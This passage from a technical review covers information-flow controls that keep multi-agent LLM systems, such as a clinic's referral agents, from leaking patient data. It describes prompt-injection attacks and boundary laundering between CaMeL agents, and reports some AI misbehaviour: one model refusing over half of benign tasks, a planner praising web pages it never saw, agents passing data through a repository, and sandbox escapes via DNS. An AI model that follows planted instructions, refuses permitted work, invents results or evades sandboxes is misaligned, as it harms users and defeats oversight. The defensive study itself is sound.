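| Model and agent | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, basic, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, basic, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 42 |
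| GPT-4o, FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50 |
| o1, basic, no checks | 70.0 | 82.0 | 96.2 | 87.6 | 84 |
| o1, basic, with checks | 48.0 | 75.0 | 37.5 | 17.1 | 44 |
| o1, FIDES, with checks | 64.5 | 68.0 | 56.2 | 54.3 | 61 |

The paper claims that, with o1, FIDES completes 16% more tasks than the basic agent under the same kind of checks. Its completion rate is 23 percentage points lower than that of an unprotected agent. Some of that loss is intended, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is meant to prevent.

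The experiment is better evidence about prompt injection than about personal data. Its policy for email and chat messages allowed confidential data to go to an unauthorised reader if the context was trusted, on the assumption that the user had intended it. An agent could therefore have emailed a record to the wrong person without having been attacked. The listed policies also cover a tool that posts web pages but none that reads them, although reading a page can leak data too. If a clinic enforced confidentiality in every context, its agents would probably complete fewer tasks than the table suggests, but the experiment did not measure this.

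### Leaks through an agent's choices

FIDES guarantees what Costa and colleagues call explicit secrecy, which means that labelled data does not flow directly to a forbidden place. It does not cover what an outsider can infer from which tools the agent calls or in what order. Suppose a tool takes no arguments and downloads a hospital's cancer guidelines. If the agent calls it only for patients with cancer, the hospital can learn the diagnosis from the call, even though the call contains no patient data.

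*SPA* (2026) describes a system that covers this case by also labelling the conditions under which each step runs. If the agent's plan says to download the guidelines only when the record mentions cancer, the download takes on the record's label, and the policy can refuse it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal model of agents and their conversations, also tracks such decisions. It warns that guarantees ignoring them are weakest where data and control are interchangeable, which fairly describes a language model's context. Its own guarantee is probabilistic, because language models produce their output partly at random.

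Costa and colleagues rejected a stronger guarantee for FIDES as too restrictive. They say it would essentially forbid the use of any tool that may write to a public place once any tool may have read secret data. That is close to the lock described at the start of this discussion, which is crude but closes a route that FIDES leaves open.

### Why labels spread too far

In the two-level example, the join can raise the context's label but never lower it. Once a record has raised the label, everything the agent writes afterwards carries that label, even if it is unrelated to the record. If the web agent needs to check the opening hours again after step 2, the gate blocks the same request it allowed in step 1.

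Security researchers call this label creep, and the problem predates AI agents. *An Empirical Study of Information Flows in Real-World JavaScript* (2019) measured it in ordinary programs. A method that followed only copied values produced 45.4% less label creep than a stricter method that also followed some of the program's decisions. A tracker can see which variables a conventional program uses in a calculation, but any word in a language model's context might affect any later word. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) says that for now the model's output has to carry the labels of all its inputs, which leads to a "label explosion" in which every piece of data has every label and the labels are useless.

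Splitting the work among agents helps only partly. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated groups of agents that split tasks of 20 tool calls. An agent that received or passed on secret data kept the high label from then on. The researchers counted the calls that involved that label and compared each arrangement with an ideal one that had only the direct links the task required.

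With five working agents and four sensitive calls per task, routing messages through a central coordinator raised the share of calls labeled high to about 5 percentage points above the ideal. A hierarchy added about 4 points and a ring about 3. Linking every agent directly to every other added nothing, because no message had to pass through an agent that did not need it. The clinic's system uses a central coordinator, the arrangement that added the most.

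Using more agents also reduced the spread, but the number of links to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents. If every agent can contact every other, five agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents helped too, which supports the clinic's decision to have a separate records agent. Even the ideal arrangement left some calls under the high label. The simulation used no language model and counted high labels rather than failed tasks, so it is better for comparing designs than for predicting how much work a real system would lose.

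### Hiding values in variables

An agent often has to pass on a value that it doesn't need to read. FIDES therefore checks each part of a tool's result before the model sees it. If a part's label would raise the label of the context, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can use the name as an argument in a later call. Ordinary code then substitutes the real value, which still has its original label, and checks the call against the policy.

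In the clinic, the records database would return the patient's record as a set of variables. The coordinator could request a drug check using the drug variable and an email using the referral variables. Its own context would stay public, so it could look up the opening hours again. If an attack made the coordinator put the patient's name in the drug query instead, the gate would refuse the call because the name's label would not list the drug database as a reader.

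Some tasks depend on the content of the data. For example, the coordinator may need to know whether the patient takes a blood thinner to decide what to do next. FIDES can send this question to a second, isolated model that has no tools, and can restrict the answer to a yes or no or to a choice from a short list. The label then records the answer's type as well as its sensitivity, so a policy can accept a yes or no where it would refuse free text. Each yes or no reveals at most one bit, but a series of answers can reveal more, so the system has to limit how many the agent can get.

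The AgentDojo tests leave much of this unproven, because FIDES hid values in them only for being untrusted, never for being confidential, and did not use restricted answers. The tests do show that using variables lowers task completion. With GPT-4o and policy checks switched off, FIDES completed 23.7 percentage points fewer tasks than the basic agent, partly because the model confused variable names or did not use the isolated model when it should have. With o1, the gap was 6.3 points. Both models are old, and current ones may well handle variables better.

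### Tracing which inputs influenced an output

If a system could show that the patient's record had no effect on a request for opening hours, the request would not need the record's label. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) measures such effects inside the model. It slightly changes the numbers that represent one passage of the input and measures how much the probabilities of the next word change. If they hardly change, the passage had little influence.

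They express the influence in bits, using a simplified model of the system as a noisy channel. With a single number going in and a single number coming out, the formula is

½ log₂(1 + *τa*²) bits,

where *τ* is the size of the random changes to the input and *a* is how strongly the output responds to them. If the output doesn't respond at all, *a* is zero and so is the flow. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains an instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The planted instruction contributes 82 bits to the agent's recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's hiring criteria and 16 from the rest of the text.

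GIF found nearly all the harmful flows in three benchmarks, and it worked even when it used a much smaller model in place of the one under test. Štorek and colleagues also give a machine-checked proof that their measure does not understate the true flow, but the proof covers only small changes around one particular prompt, under certain mathematical assumptions. They say it does not verify any deployed model. A different patient's record could affect the output in ways that small changes to the original record do not reveal.

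Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, work from the agent's logs instead, so they need no access to the model's internals. Their system, NeuroTaint, builds a graph of where each piece of data came from, and saves the graph with the agent's memory so that it lasts from one session to the next. For each sensitive tool call, it then looks for evidence that earlier data had an effect:

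1. It checks whether the call contains a unique marker that it had attached to the source text.
2. It looks for shared sequences of characters.
3. It compares the meaning of the two texts, first as a whole and then in smaller pieces, to catch paraphrases.
4. If it finds nothing, it replaces the source with a neutral placeholder and asks a language model whether the agent would still have made the call.

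The last check is meant to catch cases where something the agent read influences its actions without being copied into its output. For example, an email might announce a new policy of forwarding all messages to an outside address, and the agent might later forward an ordinary customer message there. The forwarded message contains no text from the policy email, but the agent would not have sent it without that email.

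Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on TaintBench, their own set of 400 scenarios based on 20 agent frameworks. In 200 of them, data from the source was meant to affect the sensitive call. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms, for a recall of 93.5% and a precision of 92.1%. It detected 37 of the 40 cases in which the influence left no copied text. Most of its 13 misses involved repeated paraphrasing or data retrieved from memory, and most of the false alarms came from texts that only shared a topic.

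Cai and colleagues' version of FIDES did much worse, finding 108 of the 200 flows and raising 106 false alarms. False alarms are expected because FIDES labels everything that follows a source. But the same rule should catch nearly every flow within a single session, so the misses are harder to explain. This version also flagged nothing on four of the frameworks. The comparison therefore probably reflects how FIDES was set up more than any weakness in its labels.

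NeuroTaint examines a log after the agents have finished, so it cannot trigger a lock. A faster version could, but it would still need a threshold for how much similarity or influence counts as a flow. Any threshold low enough to catch every flow would also flag many harmless calls. At NeuroTaint's miss rate of 6.5%, the chance of missing at least one of ten flows is about 49% if misses are independent. An attacker could raise that chance by rewording the planted text until it scored below the threshold.

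A conservative label stays on everything the model writes once the record has been in its context. Paraphrasing the record can't remove the label, because the rule has no detection threshold to fall below. For this guarantee to hold, the initial labels must be correct and every call must pass through a gate, but nobody has to understand what the model did with the data. The clinic could use a tracer to search its logs for leaks or to find labels that are blocking useful work, but it should not let a tracer remove a label from text that an agent is about to send to a stranger.

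## How personal data and its restrictions pass from agent to agent

A host can keep a label on everything an agent writes by labelling that agent's whole context. But the records agent usually finishes by sending a message to the coordinator. The message enters the coordinator's context, which a different host may manage. The label protects the patient only if the first host sends it with the message and the second host applies it. The message may also contain far more of the patient's record than the coordinator needs.

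### How much agents tell one another

*AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), from Polytechnique Montréal, measures how much sensitive data agents share with each other. It uses 1,000 tasks, 250 each in healthcare, finance, law and corporate administration. Each task typically comes with 29 sensitive fields but needs only about three of them. Two experts per domain judged which fields were necessary. For example, a scheduling agent needs a patient's name and preferred times but not the diagnosis. A run counts as leaking if an unneeded field appears, even paraphrased.

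Each of five models did every task twice, once as a single agent and once as a coordinator with one worker. After exclusions, 4,979 pairs of runs remained. The researchers measured three channels at full scale: final answers, messages between agents and shared memory. The benchmark can also monitor data sent to tools, data returned by tools, logs and saved files.

| Where an unneeded field appeared | One agent | Two agents |
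|---|---|---|
| Final answer | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

The pairs of agents exposed less data in their final answers but exposed data in more runs overall. El Yagoubi and colleagues point out that the coordinator received a more structured prompt, which could have made its answers shorter. That prompt, rather than the division of work, may explain why the final answers exposed less data.

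Their headline claim is that checking only final answers misses 41.7% of violations. That figure is actually the share of all runs in which the answer was clean but a message or the memory was not (2,076 of 4,979). About 3,430 runs leaked somewhere, so an audit of final answers would miss about 60% of the leaking runs. The share varies a lot between models:

| Model | Leaks in final answer | Leaks in messages | Leaking runs that an answer-only audit misses |
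|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 61% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 51% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 45% |

An audit that checks only the models' answers misses the largest share of leaks in the models whose answers leak the least. A clinic that judged Claude 3.5 Sonnet only by its answers would see about three leaks in every hundred runs and miss another 25.

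Most of these leaks are exposure rather than exfiltration, because the data stayed inside the system. El Yagoubi and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that needless sharing may still break the GDPR's rule on data minimisation, and that a compromised agent or a badly kept log could later turn it into a breach. They also define a leak inconsistently. Their formula exempts the fields a task needs, but a table of definitions prohibits every sensitive field in internal messages. If they applied the table's rule, some of the 68.8% would be legitimate sharing.

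All five models are old, and each system had only two agents. Message leak rates ranged from 28% to 96% across models, so the average is a poor predictor of how a current model would behave.

The most important finding for defenders is that attacks barely changed how often messages leaked sensitive data. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs with no attack, 70.6% with weaker attacks and 66.3% with stronger ones. In a smaller test of four popular agent frameworks without attacks, the rate was only 28% to 35%. El Yagoubi and colleagues attribute this gap to attacks, but attacks can't explain it because the rate in the larger test was 69.3% even without them. The two tests probably used different tasks or settings. El Yagoubi and colleagues also report that 80% of attacks succeeded, but they count an attack as successful if any sensitive field leaked during the run, and most runs without an attack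 leaked too.

In another sample of 100 tasks per model, the agents put sensitive data into calls to outside tools in 62% to 86% of cases. Those calls leave the system, so this is exfiltration whenever the tool's operator has no right to the data.

### Checking the messages

A gate between agents could look for personal data in each message. El Yagoubi and colleagues compared several detectors on 1,000 passages:

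| Method | Leaks found | Harmless passages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for planted markers | 8.0% | 0.0% |
| Markers, plus patterns and names | 18.0% | 0.2% |
| Language model as judge | 92.6% | 6.2% |
| All of these together | 93.4% | 4.8% |

The first method looks only for strings that the researchers planted in the data, so a clinic could not use it on real records. The judge catches most of the paraphrases that patterns miss, such as a remark that a patient is being treated for diabetes. But the final false-alarm rate looks wrong. If a passage counts as a leak whenever any method flags it, adding methods cannot produce fewer false alarms than the judge alone.

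The main judge was a model with 7 billion parameters, small enough for the clinic to run on its own machines. The judge has to read the messages, so sending them to a hosted model would be another disclosure.

The next table shows how common defences performed when there was no attack on a smaller set of tasks, chosen because they tend to cause disclosures. LlamaGuard and PromptGuard are filters from Meta.

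| Defence | Leaks in final answer | Leaks inside the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 31% |
| Privacy instructions in the prompt | 19% | 29% |
| Separate roles for agents | 22% | 28% |
| Filter on final answers | 1% | 31% |
| LlamaGuard | 6% | 30% |
| PromptGuard | 8% | 29% |

None of the measures, including giving agents separate roles, reduced internal leaks by more than three percentage points. This is a problem for the clinic, which relies on keeping the records agent apart from the web agent.

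The researchers then built an interceptor that checks messages and memory entries and masks any sensitive field the channel is not supposed to carry. In 120 tasks, it cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, which is a good tradeoff for a clinic. But the interceptor had the benchmark's own list of sensitive fields and where each was allowed. A clinic could write such a list for referrals, but could hardly write one for every question a receptionist might ask. When the researchers tried a cruder rule that banned agents from sharing any sensitive data, success fell to between 35% and 65% in a separate set of 50 tasks.

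Masking also cannot stop the mail agent from sending the patient's name and medical details to the wrong address, because the agent needs that data and the interceptor has to let it through. The data needs a label that restricts where it can go next.

### How a summary loses its label

Suppose the clinic has labelled a patient's record so that only its staff and the hospital's referral desk may read it. The records agent tells the coordinator that the patient takes a blood thinner and that someone should check it before the procedure. The label can disappear at three points:

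- **When the agent writes the summary.** The sentence is new text. If the system attaches labels only to stored records and exact copies, it treats the sentence as unlabelled.
- **When the message travels.** A plain-text message has no separate place for a label. The agent could write "confidential" at the top, but the next agent might leave the word out of its own summary.
- **When the message arrives.** The recipient's host may treat the message as a request from its user. FIDES, for example, labels user messages public by default.

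The third failure can also remove the warning that a text is untrusted. If the web agent passes on a planted instruction, the next agent's host may then trust it as if the user had written it.

To prevent this, ordinary code has to label each message with the join of all the labels in the sender's context. It sends the label in a field the model cannot edit, and the recipient's host joins it to the label of the recipient's context. A2A messages can carry structured data alongside text, so they have room for such a field, but the programs at both ends have to agree on what it means.

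This keeps the label but adds to label creep, most of all in a broadcast design, where every agent receives every message and one patient's record would restrict every agent. A system can avoid much of this creep by sending the data separately from the instruction, so that the receiving model never reads the data.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

CaMeL, a 2025 design for single agents, already separates the two inside one agent:

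1. A planner model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program that specifies which tools to call and in what order.
2. Ordinary code runs the program and, as in FIDES, keeps each tool's result in a variable that the planner never reads.
3. An isolated model, also as in FIDES, summarises or interprets text when the program needs it.
4. The code tracks where each value came from and can check a policy before every tool call.

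A planted instruction can distort the isolated model's summary, but it cannot add a tool call to the program. Under this property, called control-flow integrity, the agent's tool calls stay within a plan based only on the user's request and other trusted information.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, showed that a group of agents can lose this property even if each agent has it. They built three CaMeL agents: an orchestrator that delegates, one agent that reads a database and one that sends notifications. A user asked them to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outside address.

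The instruction did not change the programs of the orchestrator or the database agent, but the orchestrator's program pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as its user's words and added the outside email to its own program. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering.

They also prove that the problem is general, assuming that any agent can include a tool's result in a request to another agent. In any system with at least two agents and one tool that can return untrusted text, that text can reach a planner. If the agent with the tool has a subordinate, it can pass the text down in a request. If it has none, it returns the text to the agent above it, which can include the text in its next request. The clinic's web agent has no subordinate, so text from a planted page can travel up to the coordinator and then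 down to the mail agent.

The proof shows only that some request will cause this, not how often it happens. Protecting agents individually still blocks attacks that need to take over a particular agent's plan. When Peters-Gill and colleagues repeated a known attack of that kind, it failed in all five trials, though five trials are too few to rule out a fairly high success rate.

Multi-CaMeL splits each request that one agent sends another into an instruction and data. The receiving agent's planner reads the instruction in ordinary language. The data travels separately as named values, which the planner can refer to but not read. The code rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. When a value moves to another agent, the code keeps a record of its origin and permitted readers attached to it.

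The clinic's referral could use the same arrangement:

| Message | Instruction that the planner reads | Values sent separately | Who may read the values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator to web agent, step 1 | Find this hospital's opening hours | None | Not applicable |
| Web agent to coordinator | None | The opening hours, marked untrusted | Anyone |
| Records agent to coordinator, step 2 | None | The fields of the record | Staff and the referral desk; for the drug and procedure, also the drug database |
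| Coordinator to web agent, step 3 | Check whether this drug interferes with this procedure | The drug and the procedure | Staff, the referral desk and the drug database |
| Coordinator to mail agent, step 4 | Send this referral to the hospital's referral desk | The referral | Staff and the referral desk |

The mail agent's planner receives a request to send a referral, but not the referral's contents. An instruction hidden in the hospital's page stays in a value and cannot become part of that request.

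### What multi-CaMeL costs

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested the design on MultiAgentDojo, their version of the AgentDojo benchmark with the tools divided among several agents. They ran 949 attacks on each model in each set-up. No attack succeeded against multi-CaMeL. The table gives the other attack rates and the share of 97 ordinary tasks that the agents completed when not under attack.

| Model | Attacks succeeding, no CaMeL | Attacks succeeding, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, no CaMeL | Tasks, CaMeL in each agent | Tasks, multi-CaMeL |
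|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5's task rates leave out refusals. It refused 52 of the 97 tasks even though they contained no attack, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with prompt injection.

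On average, attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL. The drop from 0.2% to zero represents about nine attacks out of 4,745, all of which used boundary laundering. Because the benchmark rarely triggers the failure that multi-CaMeL is meant to fix, the three-agent demonstration and the proof are better reasons to adopt it than the benchmark result. GPT-5.5's perfect score without protection doesn't justify leaving protection out, because Peters-Gill and colleagues note that attackers who adapted their methods have succeeded against every leading model in a large public test.

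The multi-CaMeL paper describes the extra performance loss from multi-CaMeL, compared with individual protection, as modest. That is fair for the industrial maintenance benchmark AssetOpsBench, where the average loss was 3.2 percentage points, but on MultiAgentDojo, GPT-4.1 lost 13 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more than 15. The strongest models generally did better, but not consistently. Compared with no protection, GPT-5.5 lost 8 points on AssetOpsBench and 21 on MultiAgentDojo, while Fable 5 lost about 21 and 7.

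Most of the failures occurred because the planner has to finish its program before it sees any data. When the record shows that the patient has a pacemaker, the coordinator can ask for an extra check only if its program already provides for one.

Even some tasks that count as completed are doubtful. In one run that Peters-Gill and colleagues present as a success, a user asked for feedback on two people's websites. The orchestrator's program fetched the pages, but its planner had already written the feedback, including praise for a "clean design" that it had never seen. A planner that wrote a referral letter in the same way would invent the patient's history. The clinic should have ordinary code fill in a template from the record, or let the isolated model write the letter.

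Programs can also pass on the wrong data without detecting the error. In several AssetOpsBench runs, an agent could not find data for the requested machine or dates and returned data for similar ones, and the orchestrator's program continued. If the records agent returned the record of another patient with a similar name, the clinic's coordinator could forward that person's details to the hospital. A label listing who may read the record would not stop the email if that patient's label also listed the referral desk, so the code should compare patient numbers as well.

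Peters-Gill and colleagues tested Multi-CaMeL without any policies on where data may go. Their experiments therefore test whether an attacker can change the plan, but provide little evidence about whether a valid plan sends personal data to the wrong person. Multi-CaMeL keeps the information needed to enforce such policies, but the researchers leave testing them to future work.

Untrusted data can still decide which branch of a program runs, and an outsider who sees the resulting request can learn something from it, much as in ZombieAgent. The code also misses some indirect dependencies, so if a program sets a value to "yes" or "no" depending on a web page, the code may wrongly treat that value as trusted. The design covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each has one superior. Agents that talk as equals or share a memory need other rules.

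### Holding messages until the end of the task

A gate can also track labels across all the agents and delay irreversible actions. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, designed for harmful tasks that agents have split into innocent-looking parts. For example, one agent might read a password, a second might rewrite the text and a third might email it. To a gate that checked only the third agent's action, this would look like an ordinary email.

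SafeFlow's default policy has seven labels. Two mark sources, namely sensitive data and credentials. Four mark sinks, which are actions that could do harm: sending data outside, running code, using special privileges and destroying data. The last marks text that tries to change the agents' instructions. The system works as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and assigns the first labels.
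2. The planner divides the task. Code draws a graph of the subtasks, messages and tool calls, and copies the labels along every delegation, message, rewrite and summary.
3. A language model collects the earlier evidence that bears on each step.
4. Reversible actions run immediately. The system stages irreversible ones, which means that it prepares them but does not carry them out.
5. Code checks the graph for forbidden paths, such as one from a password to an outside email. It then releases the staged actions or discards them.

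As in FIDES, rewriting the password does not remove its label.

Dai and colleagues tested SafeFlow on four benchmarks of harmful agent behaviour. On average, it reduced attack success from 69.3% to 12.7% and completion of harmless tasks from about 95% to 91%. Three existing defences, which examined only prompts or pending actions, left between 27.5% and 45.7% of attacks successful.

One test isolated the effect of losing labels between agents. When only three of the seven labels could pass from one agent to another, attack success rose to 22.8%. Removing three labels from the policy altogether had almost the same effect, at 22.1%. In a related test, attack success was 25.4% when the system could examine only each step's local evidence and 12.4% when it could use everything that came before.

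SafeFlow's remaining failure rate of 12.7% is high for a system that protects medical records, although the benchmarks cover dangerous code and other harmful actions as well as data leaks. The rate rose to about 23% when attackers tried to hide the evidence, and to 32% with the strongest of four techniques for disguising harmful requests. A language model assigns the initial labels, and if it misses a sensitive source, the later rules have no label to follow. The clinic could instead take the labels from its records database and use SafeFlow's graph to carry them.

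By default, SafeFlow classes fetching or browsing a web page as reading, so an agent could put a patient's details in a web address without triggering the rule on sending data outside. The clinic would have to reclassify page requests as sending, and SafeFlow would then hold them until the end of the task. This staging is useful mainly for messages that need no reply, such as the referral email in step 4. It would not work for the drug check in step 3, because the agents need the answer before they can continue.

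SafeFlow also added fairly little overhead, averaging 3.7 extra model calls and 8.8 extra seconds per harmful task, though Dai and colleagues tested only small workflows of three to ten steps.

### Data that outlasts the request

Agents often store information in shared memory for later use. In AgentLeak, every run with a leak in memory also had one in a message or the final answer, so counting memory did not increase the number of runs with a leak. But the test did not follow the data into later sessions, where an agent that never received the original message could read the data from memory.

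*SPA* describes a way to keep labels on stored data by splitting each stored result into the value, its label and a description. On later user requests, the planner receives only the description, which gives the data's type, its meaning and why an earlier plan produced it. If the planner needs the value, it adds a retrieval step to its plan. That step returns the value with its original label while the plan is running, without revealing the value to the planner.

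Code checks the whole plan against the labels before any tool runs. If the plan fails, SPA ends the request, because a planner allowed to try again could keep changing an unsafe plan until one version passed.

The design is meant to stop attacks that begin on one day and take effect on another. Suppose an agent stores a supplier's invoice on Monday after an attacker has replaced the account number, and on Tuesday the user asks the agent to pay it. The planner never reads the invoice, so an instruction hidden in it cannot change the plan. The account number also still has its untrusted label when the plan reaches the payment tool.

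| Benchmark | Attack success with label checks | Tasks completed without label checks | Tasks completed with label checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, single requests | 0.0% | 53.0% | 29.0% |
| AgentDojo-MQ, linked requests | 0.2% | 62.5% | 35.3% |

The main cause of this loss was the rule that untrusted data may not control important actions. That rule would block an honest invoice as well as a forged one, because both come from outside. Hiding stored values from the planner had a smaller effect. When an earlier result was available, later requests retrieved it 95.4% of the time without label checks and 89.9% with them. A clinic that mainly wants to keep records private could use the confidentiality labels and relax some of the trust rules, but these results do not show how many tasks would then succeed.

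SPA protects a single agent that serves many requests. Several agents could use the same kind of store if ordinary code handled every read and write and restored the labels each time. Each entry should have its own label, because a single label for the whole store would have to match its most sensitive entry. The system would also have to prevent agents from exchanging data outside the store, as OpenAI's models did when they used a software repository as a message board.

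Staff requests need a confidential label here too, because SPA's planner can read records of earlier requests. Any text the planner writes into a plan gets the same label as user requests. If that label were public, a patient's name that a receptionist typed on Monday could appear in a web search on Tuesday.

### Agents from outside the organisation

An outside agent can be a product that the clinic installs or a service that another organisation runs. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) deals with agents that are installed. It compares them to apps on Android phones, where an app with access to a user's Gmail credentials can pass them to another app that has internet access.

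SEAgent, a system by Ji and colleagues, gives every agent, tool and database fixed security attributes. Code outside the models traces how information moves between these components, and administrators write policies for the paths it may take. Depending on the path, SEAgent allows an action, blocks it or asks the user. Ji and colleagues report that no attack in their tests succeeded, including those that used untrusted agents or tricked a trusted agent into misusing its access.

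The tests assume that the tools come from a trusted supplier and that the attacker cannot interfere with the running system. An installed agent can meet these conditions even if its developer gave it malicious instructions, because its messages and tool calls pass through the clinic's gate. An agent on the hospital's servers does not meet them, because the gate can inspect only what the clinic sends to that agent and what comes back, not what the agent does in between.

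Suppose the hospital replaces its referral mailbox with an A2A agent. The clinic could attach a label saying that only the referral desk may read the patient's details. A well-designed agent would obey it, but another might discard the label, store the details in shared memory or pass them to a contractor's agent. The clinic has no technical way to prevent this after sending the message. A contract can require the hospital to respect the label, but it can't stop a leak, only give the clinic a remedy afterward.

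The gate therefore has to treat a message to an outside agent as a disclosure to that agent's whole organisation and any contractors it may use. It should check whether all of these readers are allowed to see each value in the message, and remove fields the recipient does not need.

Replies from outside agents need labels too. In SPA, a tool's result inherits the restrictions on whatever the agent sent to the tool, and the same rule suits an outside agent's reply. Even a reply of just "confirmed for Tuesday" reveals that a particular patient has an appointment. The clinic should also mark the reply as untrusted, even if it arrives labeled as trusted. An outside agent may ask for stricter handling of its own data, but its labels should not be able to loosen the clinic's rules. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled that agent could have its instructions treated as the user's.

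## When to lock network tools

Fixed limits keep the clinic's agents under the strictest rules even when nobody opens a patient's file. A lock instead removes or narrows the agents' network tools during a session, after an event such as an agent reading personal data. The designer has to decide which event triggers the lock, which agents it covers and which tools it restricts.

### Five moments to restrict the network

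The earliest time to lock network tools is during design, when the designer can make sure that no system has access to both personal data and the network. A clinic, for example, could use one system to browse the web and another to handle patient records, with staff carrying information between them.

Bernstein, a program that starts and coordinates coding agents, automates a narrower check. According to Bernstein's *Lethal-trifecta security model*, the program blocks any agent whose tools combine private data, untrusted input and external communication. It treats any tool missing from its register as having all three capabilities. The check runs before the agent starts, so no web page can influence the decision. But 16 of the 19 coding agents that Bernstein lists have all three capabilities by default, so a strict user must remove tools from most of them. The clinic's four agents would probably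 pass, because each has at most two of the capabilities on its own.

A gate can also lock the network tools when the clinic grants an agent access to the patient database. This is simple, but the agents lose the network even if they never open a file. Locking just before the database returns a record avoids that loss. A detector that searches incoming text triggers the lock later, because it can only act after the text arrives. Finally, the gate can leave the network open and check the labels on each outgoing call, as FIDES does.

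The table compares the five for the clinic's referral under three assumptions: a lock permanently removes every network tool from all four agents, the clinic grants database access when the referral starts, and staff read the report on an internal screen.

| Moment | 1. Opening hours | 2. Read record | 3. Drug check | 4. Email referral | 5. Report to staff | Leaks that remain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
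| Design time, with separate web and records systems | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Details that staff type into the web system |
| When the clinic grants database access | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | None through gated routes |
| Just before the record is returned | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Details the agents had before the read, such as a name in the staff's request |
| After a detector finds personal data | Yes, unless a surgeon's name on the page sets it off | Yes | Only if the detector misses the record | Only if the detector misses the record | Yes | Data the detector misses, and requests that leave before it finishes |
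| At each outgoing call | Yes | Yes | If the drug's label permits the drug database | If the record's label permits the referral desk | Yes | Unlabelled data, and what outsiders infer from the choice and timing of calls |

Checking each call is the only approach that reliably lets the whole referral through, but it requires a correct label on every piece of personal data. *MCPHunt* (2026) reports a test of such a guard on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The guard stopped leaks in eight of the nine kinds of risky task. In the ninth, where data moved from a browser to local files, 46% of cases still leaked. The test data had also entered through fetched pages, which the guard did not treat as a source of sensitive data. The paper withdraws its earlier claims that the guard worked consistently across models and did not reduce the agents' usefulness.

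An experiment on a related problem supports acting earlier. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) gave agents realistic decoy tools and memory that still contained withdrawn policies, then measured whether the agents used the tools dangerously or sent out a secret. Two controls that acted before the agent read anything reduced every measure of harm to the baseline, while one that acted at the tool was statistically indistinguishable from no defence. The experiment did not involve patient records, and a stricter control at the tool might have done better.

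### The argument for locking before the read

A request that leaves before any agent has seen a record cannot depend on that record. Let *R* be the record, *S* everything in the agents' contexts, memory and files before the read, and *X* all the requests they have sent by then. The agents produce *X* from *S*, the models' random choices and replies from outside. If those choices and replies are independent of the clinic's data, then

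I(*X*; *R*) ≤ I(*S*; *R*),

where I(*A*; *B*) is the average number of bits that *A* reveals about *B*. In other words, the requests cannot reveal more about the record than the agents already had. If *S* contains no information about the patient, the requests contain none either, and after the read there are no more requests.

The argument holds however the model behaves. A hijacked or backdoored model can disguise data or spell it out through its choice of web pages, but it can't disclose data it has not yet received. The lock therefore also prevents leaks through the agents' choices, which FIDES does not prevent.

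One condition is that *S* really contains no information about the patient. This can fail in three ways:

- **The prompt.** If a receptionist's request names the patient and the operation, the coordinator can put both into its instruction for step 1.
- **Memory.** An agent loads notes from last week's session, which mention the patient's diagnosis.
- **Another agent's message.** A billing agent has already opened the file and sends the coordinator a summary.

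The gate should treat each of these as a read and lock the network tools before delivering the text. If it did so for the receptionist's request, step 1 would fail. The clinic can avoid this with a form that has a separate field for the hospital's name. Ordinary code would pass the name to the web agent and wait for the opening hours before showing the coordinator the rest of the request.

Another condition is that all outbound traffic passes through a control that can block it. The AgentCore sandbox did not meet this condition because AWS had blocked other connections but DNS lookups still worked. Anthropic warns that an agent could also escape its sandbox and regain network access if it can change files outside the sandbox.

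Tools can also carry data past a lock if they keep it between calls. A document converter that processed a patient's letter might include part of the letter in the next file it produces, perhaps for a session that is still online. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (2026) tested starting a fresh process for every call, which removed most of the carry-over. Four kinds of attack still disclosed data in 3 of 15 runs each, and a fifth kind did so in every run, because a single call could mix items with different labels.

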